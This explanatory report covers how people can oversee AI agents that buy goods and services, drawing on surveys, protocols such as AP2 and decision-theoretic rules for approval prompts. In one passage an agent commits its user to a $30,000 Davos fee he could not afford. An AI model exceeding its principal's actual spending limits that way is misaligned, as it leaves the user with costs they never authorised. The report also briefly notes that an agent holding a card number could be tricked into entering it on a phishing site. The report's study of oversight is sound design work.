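# Overseeing AI agents that buy things for you: interface design and the limits of user control

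## What purchasing agents do and what overseeing them requires

A purchasing agent is an AI system that selects goods or services for a user and either places the order or prepares it for the user to place. Most current agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, connected to a retailer's catalogue or to a web browser that the model operates. Delegation means giving the agent authority to act without the user's approval at each step. This saves the user from searching, comparing and filling in forms, but it also removes the chances that someone shopping by hand would have had to notice the wrong size or date. Oversight, meaning a person's ability to notice and then prevent or correct the agent's mistakes, has to make up for that loss.

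Two invented purchases will serve as examples. The first is a weekly grocery order of about thirty items, costing about $90. Most of the items are the same as last week's, and a typical mistake costs a few dollars and recurs the following week if nobody corrects it. The second is a single nonrefundable hotel booking for $400. It has few details, but the user loses the full $400 if one date is wrong.

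### From request to order

An agent makes a purchase in five stages. It interprets the request, turning "the usual groceries, but no nuts this week" into a list of products and constraints. It searches one or more shops for candidates, compares them on price, delivery and fit, and fills the basket or the booking form. Then it pays, usually with a card and address the user has stored. In practice, the agent may return to an earlier stage. If the shop has run out of oat milk, for example, it goes back to searching with the basket half full.

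The user can intervene before the first stage, by writing down wishes and limits; between stages, when the agent asks a question or shows a shortlist; just before payment, when the basket is full; and after payment, for as long as the seller accepts a cancellation or a return. Intervening early takes little effort, but the user is then deciding about products the agent hasn't found yet. Just before payment everything is specific, but the user has to judge the outcome of dozens of choices at once, many of which the screen doesn't show. Intervening after payment is of little use for the hotel booking, since the money is gone.

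*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, describes these agents as running a loop of perception, decision and execution. At each step t, the agent receives a partial observation oₜ of the software, updates its internal state hₜ, and picks an action aₜ given the user's goal g and constraints c, following a policy π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c). The observation can be out of date as well as partial, so a room price that was right during the comparison may be wrong at payment. The survey also distinguishes the action the model selects from the permission the system exercises in carrying it out. Clicking "Confirm" and clicking a photograph of the room are both single clicks, but clicking "Confirm" charges $400 to a card. Controls that treat all clicks alike will therefore either interrupt the user when the agent opens a photograph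 or let the agent pay without asking.

A mistake at the first stage can persist even if the agent does every later stage well. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes how Sebastian Heyneman, a startup founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent got him one for a $30,000 fee, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, whose company Tasklet makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions.

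Wrong purchases are also common in tests. The card network Visa tested 22 models from 12 laboratories on shopping tasks, and the agents failed in about 43% of runs, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox?* In more than half of the failures, or more than a fifth of all runs, the agent bought a product that did not match the stated requirements. Users notice immediately when an agent gets stuck at the checkout, but they may not discover a wrong purchase until they open the parcel.

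### Degrees of delegation

Products differ in how much of the buying process they complete without the user. Walmart's assistant Sparky mainly recommends items. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026), a paper from the research firm Ipsos, describes the shopper as keeping every purchase decision. Target's app inside ChatGPT prepares a basket of several items, with a choice of shipping or pickup, as ConsumerAffairs reports. Inside Microsoft Copilot, Target sells directly in the conversation, and the agent buys after the shopper confirms the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can place an order without approval when a price falls to a level the customer has set.

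Alexa for Shopping also recommends products and fills carts, so the degree of delegation depends on the action and can change within one conversation. The market sometimes moves towards less autonomy. OpenAI used to let shoppers check out directly in ChatGPT but switched in 2026 to letting retailers set up their own apps there, according to The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?*. Shops can also reduce delegation by blocking agents. Meta's personal agent Muse can navigate websites, fill carts and book travel, but according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, Amazon blocks it deliberately, and Walmart, a partner, blocked it by accident with checks meant to keep out bots. In both cases, the user has to take over from the agent.

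### What effective oversight requires

An approval button alone does not give anyone oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence its operations or effects. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

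Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A user exercises it through an override, which means stopping, changing or reversing what the agent does. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. A cancel button that appears after payment for a non-refundable room would be another example. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would avert it. This knowledge need not be perfect, but someone booking a hotel has to see the dates and cancellation terms while they can still decline.

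Self-control means that the person can decide on a course of action and follow through with it, which includes being able to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. This oversight fails even with a working stop button and a clear display. Finally, fitting intentions mean that the person wants to avert the risk and will make the effort. On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together also make someone morally responsible, so a shopper who could neither see nor change a purchase is not morally responsible for it. They point out that legal responsibility may well differ.

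The paper focuses on high-risk AI, such as systems that rank job applicants. Some of its remedies, like training the overseer, do not transfer to shopping. Its conditions for effective oversight do transfer well, because the paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. The $90 order needs less than the $400 booking. The paper also warns of a role conflict that can arise when overseers use the system for their own decisions. This applies with more force to shopping because shoppers are always in that position. They should look for mistakes, but they also want the groceries done and the evening free.

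An interface can give users controls and information, but it has less influence over their attention and almost none over their motives. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies these four conditions to interface design. It acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though making the task satisfying could make suitable intentions more likely.

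### Checking costs what delegation saves

Every control creates friction by taking up the user's time and attention and interrupting them. With a purchasing agent, this friction reduces the benefit the user wanted, which is to stop attending to the purchase. Yet the user has to attend to it to catch most of the agent's mistakes.

Suppose the grocery order takes 25 minutes by hand. A user who checks thirty items for ten seconds each spends five minutes and keeps most of the time saved. Spending a full minute on each item, to find out whether a better one was available, would take half an hour, which is longer than shopping by hand. If agents got hotel bookings wrong as often as they bought the wrong product in Visa's test, and each error lost the full price, an unchecked $400 booking would carry an expected loss of more than $80. Visa tested shopping tasks in general, so this is only a rough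 estimate, but a loss of that size would justify spending three minutes checking the dates and terms.

Shoppers already complain about having to check AI's work, even when it only gives them information. The research firm Gartner surveyed 846 US consumers in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for a recent purchase, 54% said they had to double-check all the information it gave them, and 62% said the information wasted their time, according to IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026). These self-reports concern product information and don't measure how much time was lost, but they suggest that an agent whose work must be fully verified has little to offer.

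More reliable agents would reduce the conflict but not end it. Sterz and colleagues note that people have good reason to turn to other tasks when a system is dependable, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. As errors become rarer, people are less likely to be watching when one occurs. Asking for approval more often does not easily solve this, because attention also declines with repeated prompts, an effect known as approval fatigue.

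Interface researchers were arguing about this trade-off long before language models. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated it publicly, and the magazine *interactions* printed the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users see the objects of interest on the screen, act on them in small reversible steps and see the results at once. He argued that such users stay in control and know who is responsible. Maes replied that people had more to do on their computers than they could attend to, and that software that knew their habits should take over some of it. She granted that users must be able to understand an agent and take back control from it, and she saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation. Of the two purchases, filtering a page of hotels by hand is closer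 to Shneiderman's approach, while having an agent adjust a standing grocery order each week is closer to Maes's.

### How willing people are to delegate

Surveys seem to contradict each other. In a February 2026 Ipsos poll of 1,500 US adults aged 18 to 65, 27% of Generation Z (born from 1997 on) would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers (Practical Ecommerce, *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control*). In July, the media agency Croud (2026) reported that 69% of US consumers were open to AI buying for them without approval, based on a survey of 2,000 people.

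The original reports explain most of the gap. Croud asked about ten product categories and counted everyone who accepted purchases without approval in at least one. That total must be at least as high as the figure for any single category, and adding categories can raise it but not lower it. Acceptance did not exceed 27% in any single category. ConsumerAffairs repeated the 69% total without mentioning that it meant "in at least one category". Croud's (2026) press release for the United Kingdom, which gives a figure of 56%, includes that phrase in its headline.

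The Ipsos survey had a middle group that the generational figures leave out. According to Wilson, 15% of all respondents would give an agent full autonomy, and another 37% (557 people) would let it buy depending on the product or the cost. Together they make 52%, which is much closer to Croud's total.

| Permission to the agent | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and buy without approval | US Generation X and younger boomers (Practical Ecommerce) | 4% |
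| Choose and buy without approval | US Generation Z (Practical Ecommerce) | 27% |
| Full purchasing autonomy | US adults 18–65 (Wilson) | 15% |
| Full autonomy, or depending on product and cost | US adults 18–65 (sum from Wilson) | 52% |
| Buy groceries without / with approval | US consumers (Croud) | 22% / 41% |
| Buy travel without / with approval | US consumers (Croud) | 26% / 34% |
| Buy without approval in at least one of ten categories | US consumers (Croud) | 69% |

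Sponsorship probably influenced the choice of headline more than how people answered. Croud sells services that make brands more visible in AI recommendations, and its report urges brands to become "delegatable". Its headline figure of 69% supports that message better than 22% would, though the report gives both. Ipsos also has a commercial interest, since it sells research on how people shop, and its paper advises retailers to keep investing in human contact alongside AI.

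People set their limits by price, so neither headline result is much use for predicting their response to a particular purchase. Of Wilson's 557 conditional respondents, 22% chose purchases under $10, 26% chose $10 to $49, 23% chose $50 to $99, 16% chose $100 to $249, and 8% chose $250 or more. He adds the two lowest bands and concludes that 48% would allow purchases under $50. But he also describes the bands as limits, and since they sum to 95%, each respondent seems to have picked one. If so, the 48% are the people who would not allow purchases of $50 or more. At most 47% of the conditional respondents would then allow the $90 grocery order, and at most 8% would allow the $400 hotel booking. Croud's categories don't separate purchases by price. Slightly more people would allow travel purchases without approval than grocery purchases, but "travel" includes both bus tickets and non-refundable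 rooms.

People also say they are more willing to let an agent buy something if they can return it. In a survey by the marketing firm RTB House, summarized by Retail Dive, 42% of US millennials said they would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the item within seven days, compared with about a third without that option.

Few people accept full autonomy when surveys ask about it in general. Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision, even for household supplies, although 31% would let it narrow the choice. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* reports that 6% would let an agent buy on its own. Support is also low among people who already shop with AI. Of 2,000 such Americans in The Paypers' *Zeta survey on AI holiday shopping*, 9% would let it buy holiday gifts within a budget without review, 50% would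 want to approve each purchase first, and 40% would rather complete the purchase themselves. All of these surveys asked about hypothetical purchases.

Actual purchases by agents are still rare. Bain & Company, a consultancy, puts them at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. The software company Salesforce credits AI agents with about 20% of orders in the 2025 Cyber Week, as Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports, but it includes sales that AI only influenced, such as those where a person took a recommendation and then paid by hand. Surveys of shoppers also produce higher percentages than counts of transactions, because anyone who has bought through AI even once is included. In a survey by the payments firm NMI that The Paypers reported, 11% of US shoppers had completed a purchase through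 AI, and Wilson finds that 9% of consumers who know of AI tools, across 15 countries, have let one buy automatically. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, told investors that it first saw shoppers experimenting with purchases through personal agents in the third quarter of 2026.

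## Setting instructions and spending limits in advance

A mandate is the set of instructions and limits that a user gives a purchasing agent before it starts. A rule written once applies to every choice the agent makes afterwards, but the user has to write it before seeing any products.

### Writing a mandate

"The usual groceries, but no nuts this week" doesn't tell the agent what to do if the oat milk has sold out, or how much more than usual the order may cost. A fuller mandate settles such questions in advance. Here is one for each of the two purchases:

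| Field | Weekly groceries, about $90 | Hotel room, $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Last week's list, without nuts | One double room, Friday 13 to Sunday 15 November 2026 |
| Total limit | $110 a week, including delivery | $400, including taxes and fees |
| Per-item limit | $12 per product | No paid extras, such as insurance |
| Sellers | One named supermarket | The hotel's own site or one named booking site |
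| Categories | Food and cleaning products, no alcohol | Private room with bathroom, no hostels |
| Substitutions | Another brand or size, up to 15% dearer per unit; none for gluten-free items | Either of two other named hotels; no other dates |
| Refunds | Not required | Non-refundable only if every refundable room costs more than $400 |
| Expiry | Order by Thursday 20:00; mandate ends 31 December | Sunday 18 October, 20:00 |
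| If nothing fits | Leave the item out and report it; if more than five are missing, don't order | Book nothing; send the three closest rooms and the limit each one breaks |

Fields in the mandate can contradict each other. If last week's list included a muesli with hazelnuts, an agent told to repeat the list and avoid nuts can't follow both instructions. The mandate should therefore state which instruction takes priority, and this should normally be the exclusion. The last row is needed because, without it, an agent that finds no suitable room has to decide for itself whether to give up or break a limit, and which limit to break.

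A total limit catches large errors but misses small ones. With an expected weekly bill of $90 and a limit of $110, the agent can overspend by $20 every week, or $1,040 a year, without exceeding the limit. Lowering the limit to $95 cuts the possible overspending to $5 a week but also blocks more good orders. Suppose correct orders follow a normal distribution around $90 with a standard deviation of $8. A $110 limit would then block a correct order about once every three years, while a $95 limit would block about one correct order in four. A per-item limit helps because it catches a $40 bottle of olive oil even when the rest of the order is cheap.

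### Stated and enforced limits

A spending limit written in a prompt, such as "spend no more than $110", is only an instruction. The language model processes it with the rest of its input, and nothing stops the payment if the model misinterprets the limit or adds up the basket wrongly. Other people can also interfere. Bretton Auerbach, a startup founder, told CBS News that someone could trick an agent holding a card number into entering it on a phishing site.

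An enforced limit operates outside the model. The user gives the agent a virtual card or a payment token, which stands in for the card number and works only under set conditions. When the agent tries to pay, the card issuer's software checks the amount and the shop against those conditions and declines any charge that doesn't meet them. The model can't raise the limit by misreading something, and a token that works only at one supermarket is of little use to a phishing site.

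However, the issuer can enforce a condition only if it receives the information needed to check it. A card payment typically identifies the shop and the amount, but not whether the basket contains nuts or the room is for the right weekend. It also doesn't routinely include what the consumer authorized the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body that manages chip card specifications, is developing a framework to give the parties to a card payment access to that information, and has released a draft for comment.

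### How the Agent Payments Protocol records authority

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give sellers and payment companies evidence of what a user authorized. In April 2026 it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop it there. The AP2 roadmap started with purchases the user approves on the spot. Version 0.2 added purchases made while the user is absent, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

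The protocol uses "mandate" in a narrower sense, for a digitally signed document. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present to approve the $400 hotel booking, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* prescribes roughly these steps:

1. The agent prepares the booking, and the seller returns a checkout document carrying the seller's own digital signature.
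2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate that refers to this document and a Payment Mandate that names the seller, the amount and the card.
3. A "trusted surface" shows both to the user and asks for consent, for instance with a fingerprint. This screen must run on ordinary deterministic code, without a language model.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout document, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters them.
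5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies the card details. The provider verifies it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the seller, who compares the mandate with the original checkout and starts the payment. The seller's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout, and the agent receives signed receipts.

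If the agent switched the booking to another weekend after the user approved it, the hash would no longer match and the seller would have to refuse. But every check would still succeed if the user had approved the wrong weekend.

When the user will be absent for a purchase, as with the grocery order, the agent must first repeat back its interpretation of what to buy. The user then signs "open" mandates, which contain constraints instead of a finished basket. These mandates include the agent's public key so that only that agent can use them, and the specification recommends the shortest workable expiry time. A sample mandate in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is valid for one hour.

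Later, the agent fills the basket, signs "closed" mandates for that exact order with its own key, and submits them with the open ones. The seller checks the basket against the user's constraints. The credential provider checks the payment, as does the card network where applicable. To prevent duplicate orders, the agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the previous one. A seller who can't tell whether an order meets the constraints can return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

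AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key once the user has consented, so "signed by the user" is not always literally accurate. In that case, the seller and the bank rely on the company's assurance that the consent was genuine.

### Which limits the protocol can check

The constraints that AP2 defines cover only part of the mandates written out above:

| Field | Constraint in AP2 version 0.2 | Who checks it |
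|---|---|---|
| Total limit | Amount range per payment; budget across repeated payments | Credential provider, card network |
| Price per item | None | – |
| Sellers | List of allowed sellers | Seller, credential provider, card network |
| Categories | None, only lists of specific products | – |
| Substitutions | List of acceptable products for each line of the order | Seller |
| Refunds | None | – |
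| Expiry | Expiry time; range of payment dates | Whoever verifies the mandate |
| Repeat payments | Frequency and maximum number | Credential provider, card network |

The missing refund constraint matters most for the hotel. In the documentation's sample purchase, the signed checkout includes the seller's return policy, but no standard constraint compares that policy with what the user wanted. Developers can add a refund constraint by defining its name, data format and method of evaluation, but an agent could rely on it only with sellers whose software supports it.

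The standard constraints handle substitutions in the grocery order poorly. Each line of the order has a required quantity qᵢ and a list of acceptable products, and the basket contains cⱼ units of each product j. The documentation suggests treating the check as a maximum-flow problem, which finds F, the largest number of units that can be matched to lines that accept them. The order is valid only if F = Σqᵢ = Σcⱼ, meaning that the agent has filled every line and added nothing else. If the shop has run out of one of the thirty items and the user listed no alternative, the seller has to reject the entire order. The constraints can't express an instruction to leave out missing items, and someone has to turn "another brand, up to 15% dearer" into a list of product codes in advance.

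The bank sees less than the seller, because the Payment Mandate gives it the payee, the amount, the card and the hash of the checkout, but not the list of groceries. This protects the user's privacy, but it leaves the seller, who profits from the order, to check its contents against the user's constraints. A seller who ignored the constraints would run a risk, because someone settling a dispute could use the signed documents to repeat the check. The same documents can also count against the user. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the Checkout Mandate as proof that "protects business".

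Most shoppers cannot yet rely on any of this. In July 2026, the software vendor Lumar rated adoption as "early pilots" in its tracker and listed no verified production use by third parties.

Card networks are also adding controls. Visa is building payment systems for agents with spending limits and approval controls, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Like AP2's amount range, such a spending limit would block an $800 charge for the $400 room but would not detect a booking for the wrong weekend. AP2 can go further because the seller also receives a mandate and can compare the products with it. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to work alongside AP2, to the FIDO Alliance. The Paypers describe it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that the user authorized. Such a log helps to settle a dispute, but preventing a wrong purchase requires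 a check before payment.

### A budget is not consent to every choice within it

PYMNTS describes a consumer who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can pick the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. The consumer has approved the total but said nothing about the insurance or about losing the fare if plans change. Retailers such as Target still treat an agent's choices as the customer's own.

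Splitting the trip into several payments also weakens a limit that applies to each payment separately. A card that blocks any charge above $3,000 would allow four charges of $900, which come to $3,600. AP2's budget constraint avoids this by keeping a running total. If the agent has already spent s under a mandate with budget B, a new payment a goes through only if s + a ≤ B. But a $400 budget would still allow the agent to book a non-refundable room for the wrong weekend if the room cost $400 or less.

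PYMNTS presents the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms of agents' purchases, as a response to the missing record of such choices. The agent retrieves the seller's terms before committing to a purchase. A cryptographic fingerprint of the terms is recorded with the payment, and each side keeps a copy so that either can later prove which terms applied. For the holiday, this would establish that the fare was non-refundable when the agent accepted it, but not that the traveller wanted such a fare.

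PYMNTS also reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published in June 2026 by the American Arbitration Association, contradicts this, saying that the protocol is "not a checkpoint in the transaction" and doesn't slow or block a deal. The association is the better authority because it is one of the two organizations that manage the standard, so a designer who wants large purchases to wait for approval should build that pause into the agent or the payment system.

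Heyneman's agent secured him a speaking slot in Davos for $30,000, according to a *New York Times* story cited by CBS News. The agent completed its task, but it had no effective limit on cost. A mandate with a total limit of, say, $500 and the rule "if nothing fits, report back" would have required it to stop. An enforced card limit would have blocked the payment even if the agent had ignored the mandate, but the agent could still have accepted the offer by email and left Heyneman with a bill. An agent that can write messages therefore needs a limit on what it may agree to as well as on what it may pay. Andrew Lee of Tasklet told CBS News that his company doesn't recommend using such systems for shopping yet.

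### How much detail is worth writing

More detail closes some of these gaps, but it takes time to write. Suppose the grocery mandate takes 15 minutes to write. If the weekly shop would take the user 25 minutes and checking the agent's order takes five, the agent saves 20 minutes a week. The first order then saves more time than the mandate took to write, and the user can keep using the mandate for months. The hotel mandate is used only once, so if it takes ten minutes to write and the result takes three minutes to check, a user who could have found a room in 15 minutes saves only two minutes.

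Users can't put some preferences into a mandate because they discover them only when they see the options. A user who sets a limit of $400 might happily pay $410 for a quiet room, and might reject a $380 room on learning that it is above a nightclub. Writing a longer mandate doesn't solve this, because the user would have to anticipate details like the nightclub. The same problem arises in one of AP2's examples, where a user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The amount range covers the price, but the only standard constraint available for "near the main stage" is a list of specific products, which the user would have to approve before the tickets are available.

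An agent can draft most of the grocery mandate from old receipts, which show what the user likes and what it costs, and then ask the user to correct it. For the hotel, it makes more sense to start with the dates and a rough budget, look at a few rooms, and set the exact terms once the user has chosen one.

### Does editing the agent's plan help?

Correcting a draft is easier than starting from nothing, but people may not notice its flaws. Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo drew up a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulated environment. The 2×2 design varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action during execution. The agent's initial plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for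 the other three.

He and colleagues rated the plans from 1 to 5 and recorded how often the final result was correct. The figures below compare people who could not intervene at all with people who could edit only the plan:

| Task | Plan quality, unedited | Plan quality, editable | Correct results, unedited | Correct results, editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
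| Credit card payment (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| TV repair appointment (flawed plan) | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarm (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flight booking (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing improved only the currency plan and made all three correct plans worse. Across all participants, it had a statistically significant effect on results in two tasks, improving them for the currency exchange and worsening them for the alarm. Even the improvement is weak evidence that people catch misunderstandings. The agent could perform only one action per step, but the currency plan had put two transactions into one step. Participants fixed this formatting error, which the tutorial had taught them to look for, by splitting the step.

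Editing the plans did not help people calibrate their trust either. The experimenters asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a lower-rated one. About 50% of answers were calibrated, whether or not people could edit. Among those who could only read the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. These plans looked right because they were tidy and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Planning also made the task more mentally demanding and frustrating for participants.

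Checking the agent's actions during execution worked somewhat better, mainly for the trip to Japan. The plan for that trip was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With unedited plans, the share of correct results rose from 6% to 23% when people could intervene during execution. Averaged over all six tasks, however, user involvement did not significantly affect how often the result was correct.

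These results don't transfer directly to mandates. GPT-3.5-turbo is far weaker than current models, and participants could earn only £0.05 for each good plan and each correct result, so they had less reason to be careful than if they had been spending $400 of their own money. They also edited the steps the agent would take, whereas a mandate limits the outcome, and a user is more likely to know the dates of a trip than the right sequence of software actions. With better models, editing might help even less, because fewer plans would need repair and users would have more good plans to damage.

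He and colleagues suggest having the agent simulate the task first, so that people can see the outcome before deciding whether to step in. A purchasing agent can approximate this by filling the basket and stopping before payment, so that the user can see the actual products and prices and make corrections.

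## Deciding when the agent should ask

No mandate covers every decision in advance, and an agent can misapply the instructions it has. Designers can therefore add checkpoints, where the agent pauses for the user to check its work. At some checkpoints the agent shows an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one specific action, such as paying $400 for a room. Each checkpoint uses up some of the time the user saved by delegating, so a designer has to decide whether a question is worth asking and, in a task with many steps, when to ask it.

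### A rule for asking

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treated the choice between acting and asking as a problem in decision theory. Horvitz wanted to combine the two approaches that Shneiderman and Maes had argued over two years earlier. His test system at Microsoft Research, LookOut, scanned the email a user was reading and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened a calendar entry, asked the user whether to open one, or did nothing.

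Horvitz computes the expected utility of each option and picks the highest. Let g be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has the goal in question. Then

expected utility of acting = g × U₁ + (1 − g) × U₀

Here U₁ is the value of acting when the user wants the action, and U₀ is the value of acting when they don't. The equations for asking and doing nothing have the same form. Asking is typically worse than acting if the user wanted the action, and better if they didn't. So as g, the probability that the user wants the action, rises from 0 to 1, the best option changes from doing nothing to asking at one threshold, and from asking to acting at a higher one.

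With a purchasing agent, the uncertainty is whether the user would want this particular purchase. Let p be the chance that it is wrong, L the loss that the user can't recover if a wrong purchase goes through, and c the cost of the user's attention. Let d be the chance that the user catches a wrong purchase when asked about it. Horvitz has no separate symbol for d, but his utility for asking about an unwanted action can include it. In dollars, and counting a correct purchase without a question as zero, the outcomes are:

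| | Purchase is right (chance 1 − p) | Purchase is wrong (chance p) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without asking | 0 | −L |
| Ask first | −c | −c − (1 − d)L |

Buying without asking has an expected cost of pL. Asking first costs c + p(1 − d)L. The agent should therefore ask when

p × d × L > c

The values below are invented. The user's time is worth $20 an hour. A question about one doubtful grocery item, such as a substitute for the oat milk, takes 30 seconds, and a question about the hotel takes a minute.

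| | Doubtful grocery item | Hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong (p) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the user catches it (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unrecoverable loss (L) | $4 | $400 |
| Expected loss prevented (p × d × L) | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Cost of attention (c) | $0.17 | $0.33 |
| Net gain from asking | $0.03 | $9.67 |
| Asking stops paying when d falls below | 0.43 | 0.017 |

The grocery question is barely worthwhile if the user catches half of the wrong items. If the user catches only a quarter, it prevents $0.10 of losses but costs $0.17. The hotel prompt is still worthwhile at a quarter, and remains so unless the user catches fewer than about one in 60 wrong bookings. Experiments on approval prompts have measured d, the share of errors that users catch, and show that it can be low.

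Questions can also affect each other. Suppose answering the grocery question makes the user slightly less attentive to prompts in general, so d for the hotel drops from 0.50 to 0.49. This adds an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.01 × $400 = $0.20, which is more than the $0.03 gained on the groceries.

Users sometimes refuse good purchases as well, perhaps because they don't recognize a brand or misread a date. If f is the chance of refusing a correct purchase and R is the cost of doing so, asking pays only when

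p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

Suppose the user wrongly refuses 2% of good substitutes, and going without the item is an inconvenience worth $3. This adds $0.05 to the cost of the grocery question and turns its small gain into a small loss. For the hotel, suppose the user wrongly refuses 5% of good bookings and the next suitable room costs $40 more. This adds $1.90 to the cost of asking. The prompt still has a net benefit of $7.77, but the user now has to catch at least 11% of wrong bookings for it to be worthwhile, up from under 2%.

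### When neither buying nor asking is best

The rule compares asking only with buying without asking. Horvitz also considers a third option, doing nothing, which leaves the user to shop by hand and can be better than either.

A prompt with d = 0.5 lets half of the wrong bookings through, which leaves an expected loss of $10 on the hotel. If booking by hand takes 15 minutes, the agent saves only $5 worth of time. The user would do better to book the room themselves, unless they get more than about 1.3% of their own bookings wrong. If the approval screen helped them catch 90% of the agent's errors, the remaining loss would fall to $2 and the agent would be worth using. A prompt can pass the test p × d × L > c by a wide margin even when the agent isn't worth using for that purchase.

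An agent also has options between buying and doing nothing. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it displayed the whole week and let the user pick. A purchasing agent that isn't sure which hotel room to book can likewise send the user a shortlist of three.

### The cost of an interruption

The value of c depends on when the agent asks. LookOut delayed its offers of help because Horvitz had found that users wanted to read a message first and spent longer on long ones. A grocery agent with a Thursday evening deadline has even more freedom, since it can collect its questions and ask them together. Suppose the user spends 20 of the 30 seconds in the example picking up the phone and remembering what the order was about. Answering five separate questions then takes 150 seconds, but answering all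 five in one message takes 70. That lowers the cost per question from $0.17 to about $0.08.

Waiting for an answer is riskier when booking a hotel room than when buying groceries, because the room may sell out. The agent also needs a default if the user never answers. LookOut's offer of help disappeared after a while, but stayed up longer if the system estimated that the user probably wanted help. For a nonrefundable room, the default should be not to book. If a question about groceries goes unanswered, the agent can leave the item out, which is a minor inconvenience.

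Horvitz also let users set LookOut's two thresholds directly, without assigning utilities to each outcome. Shoppers do something similar when they tell an agent to ask about anything over $50, and the Ipsos survey suggests that many would set a limit of this kind. But price is a crude substitute for L, because a $60 coat that the user can return for free puts less money at risk than $30 worth of fish that they can't return.

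### How often agents buy the wrong thing

The rule needs an estimate of p, and a starting point is the Visa test in which about 43% of runs failed. Visa (2026) gave each of the 22 models 15 tasks, such as choosing a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 990 runs.

The tasks were hard because the customer didn't volunteer every requirement. In the TV task, the customer mentioned a brand that a relative had recommended and a membership with a supplier. The agent had to talk to the customer to find out about the budget, the video format the family used, and the need to play games. To pass, it had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which could be to buy nothing.

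About 23% of all runs failed but still ended in a purchase. Visa includes in this figure both mismatched products and purchases by agents that hadn't uncovered all the requirements. Some of those agents may have picked a suitable product by luck, though NDTV Profit's account implied that all the purchases were mismatched.

The relevant error rate for an approval prompt is the share of purchases the agent is about to make that are wrong. Some of the 57.2% of runs that passed may have correctly ended without a purchase, but even if all of them ended in one, about 23 of every 80 purchases (29%) would have failed the test. With p = 0.29, a hotel prompt that catches half of the errors would prevent an expected loss of $58, but an expected loss of another $58 would remain, so nobody should let such an agent book nonrefundable rooms.

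The values of 0.05 and 0.10 used above are guesses, set much lower because a mandate with exact dates, or a list copied from last week, leaves few requirements unstated. Visa has not yet extended its benchmark to checkout, payment and order placement, where further errors can occur. Visa also sells products meant to make agents' purchases more trustworthy, so it benefits if people think trust is a problem.

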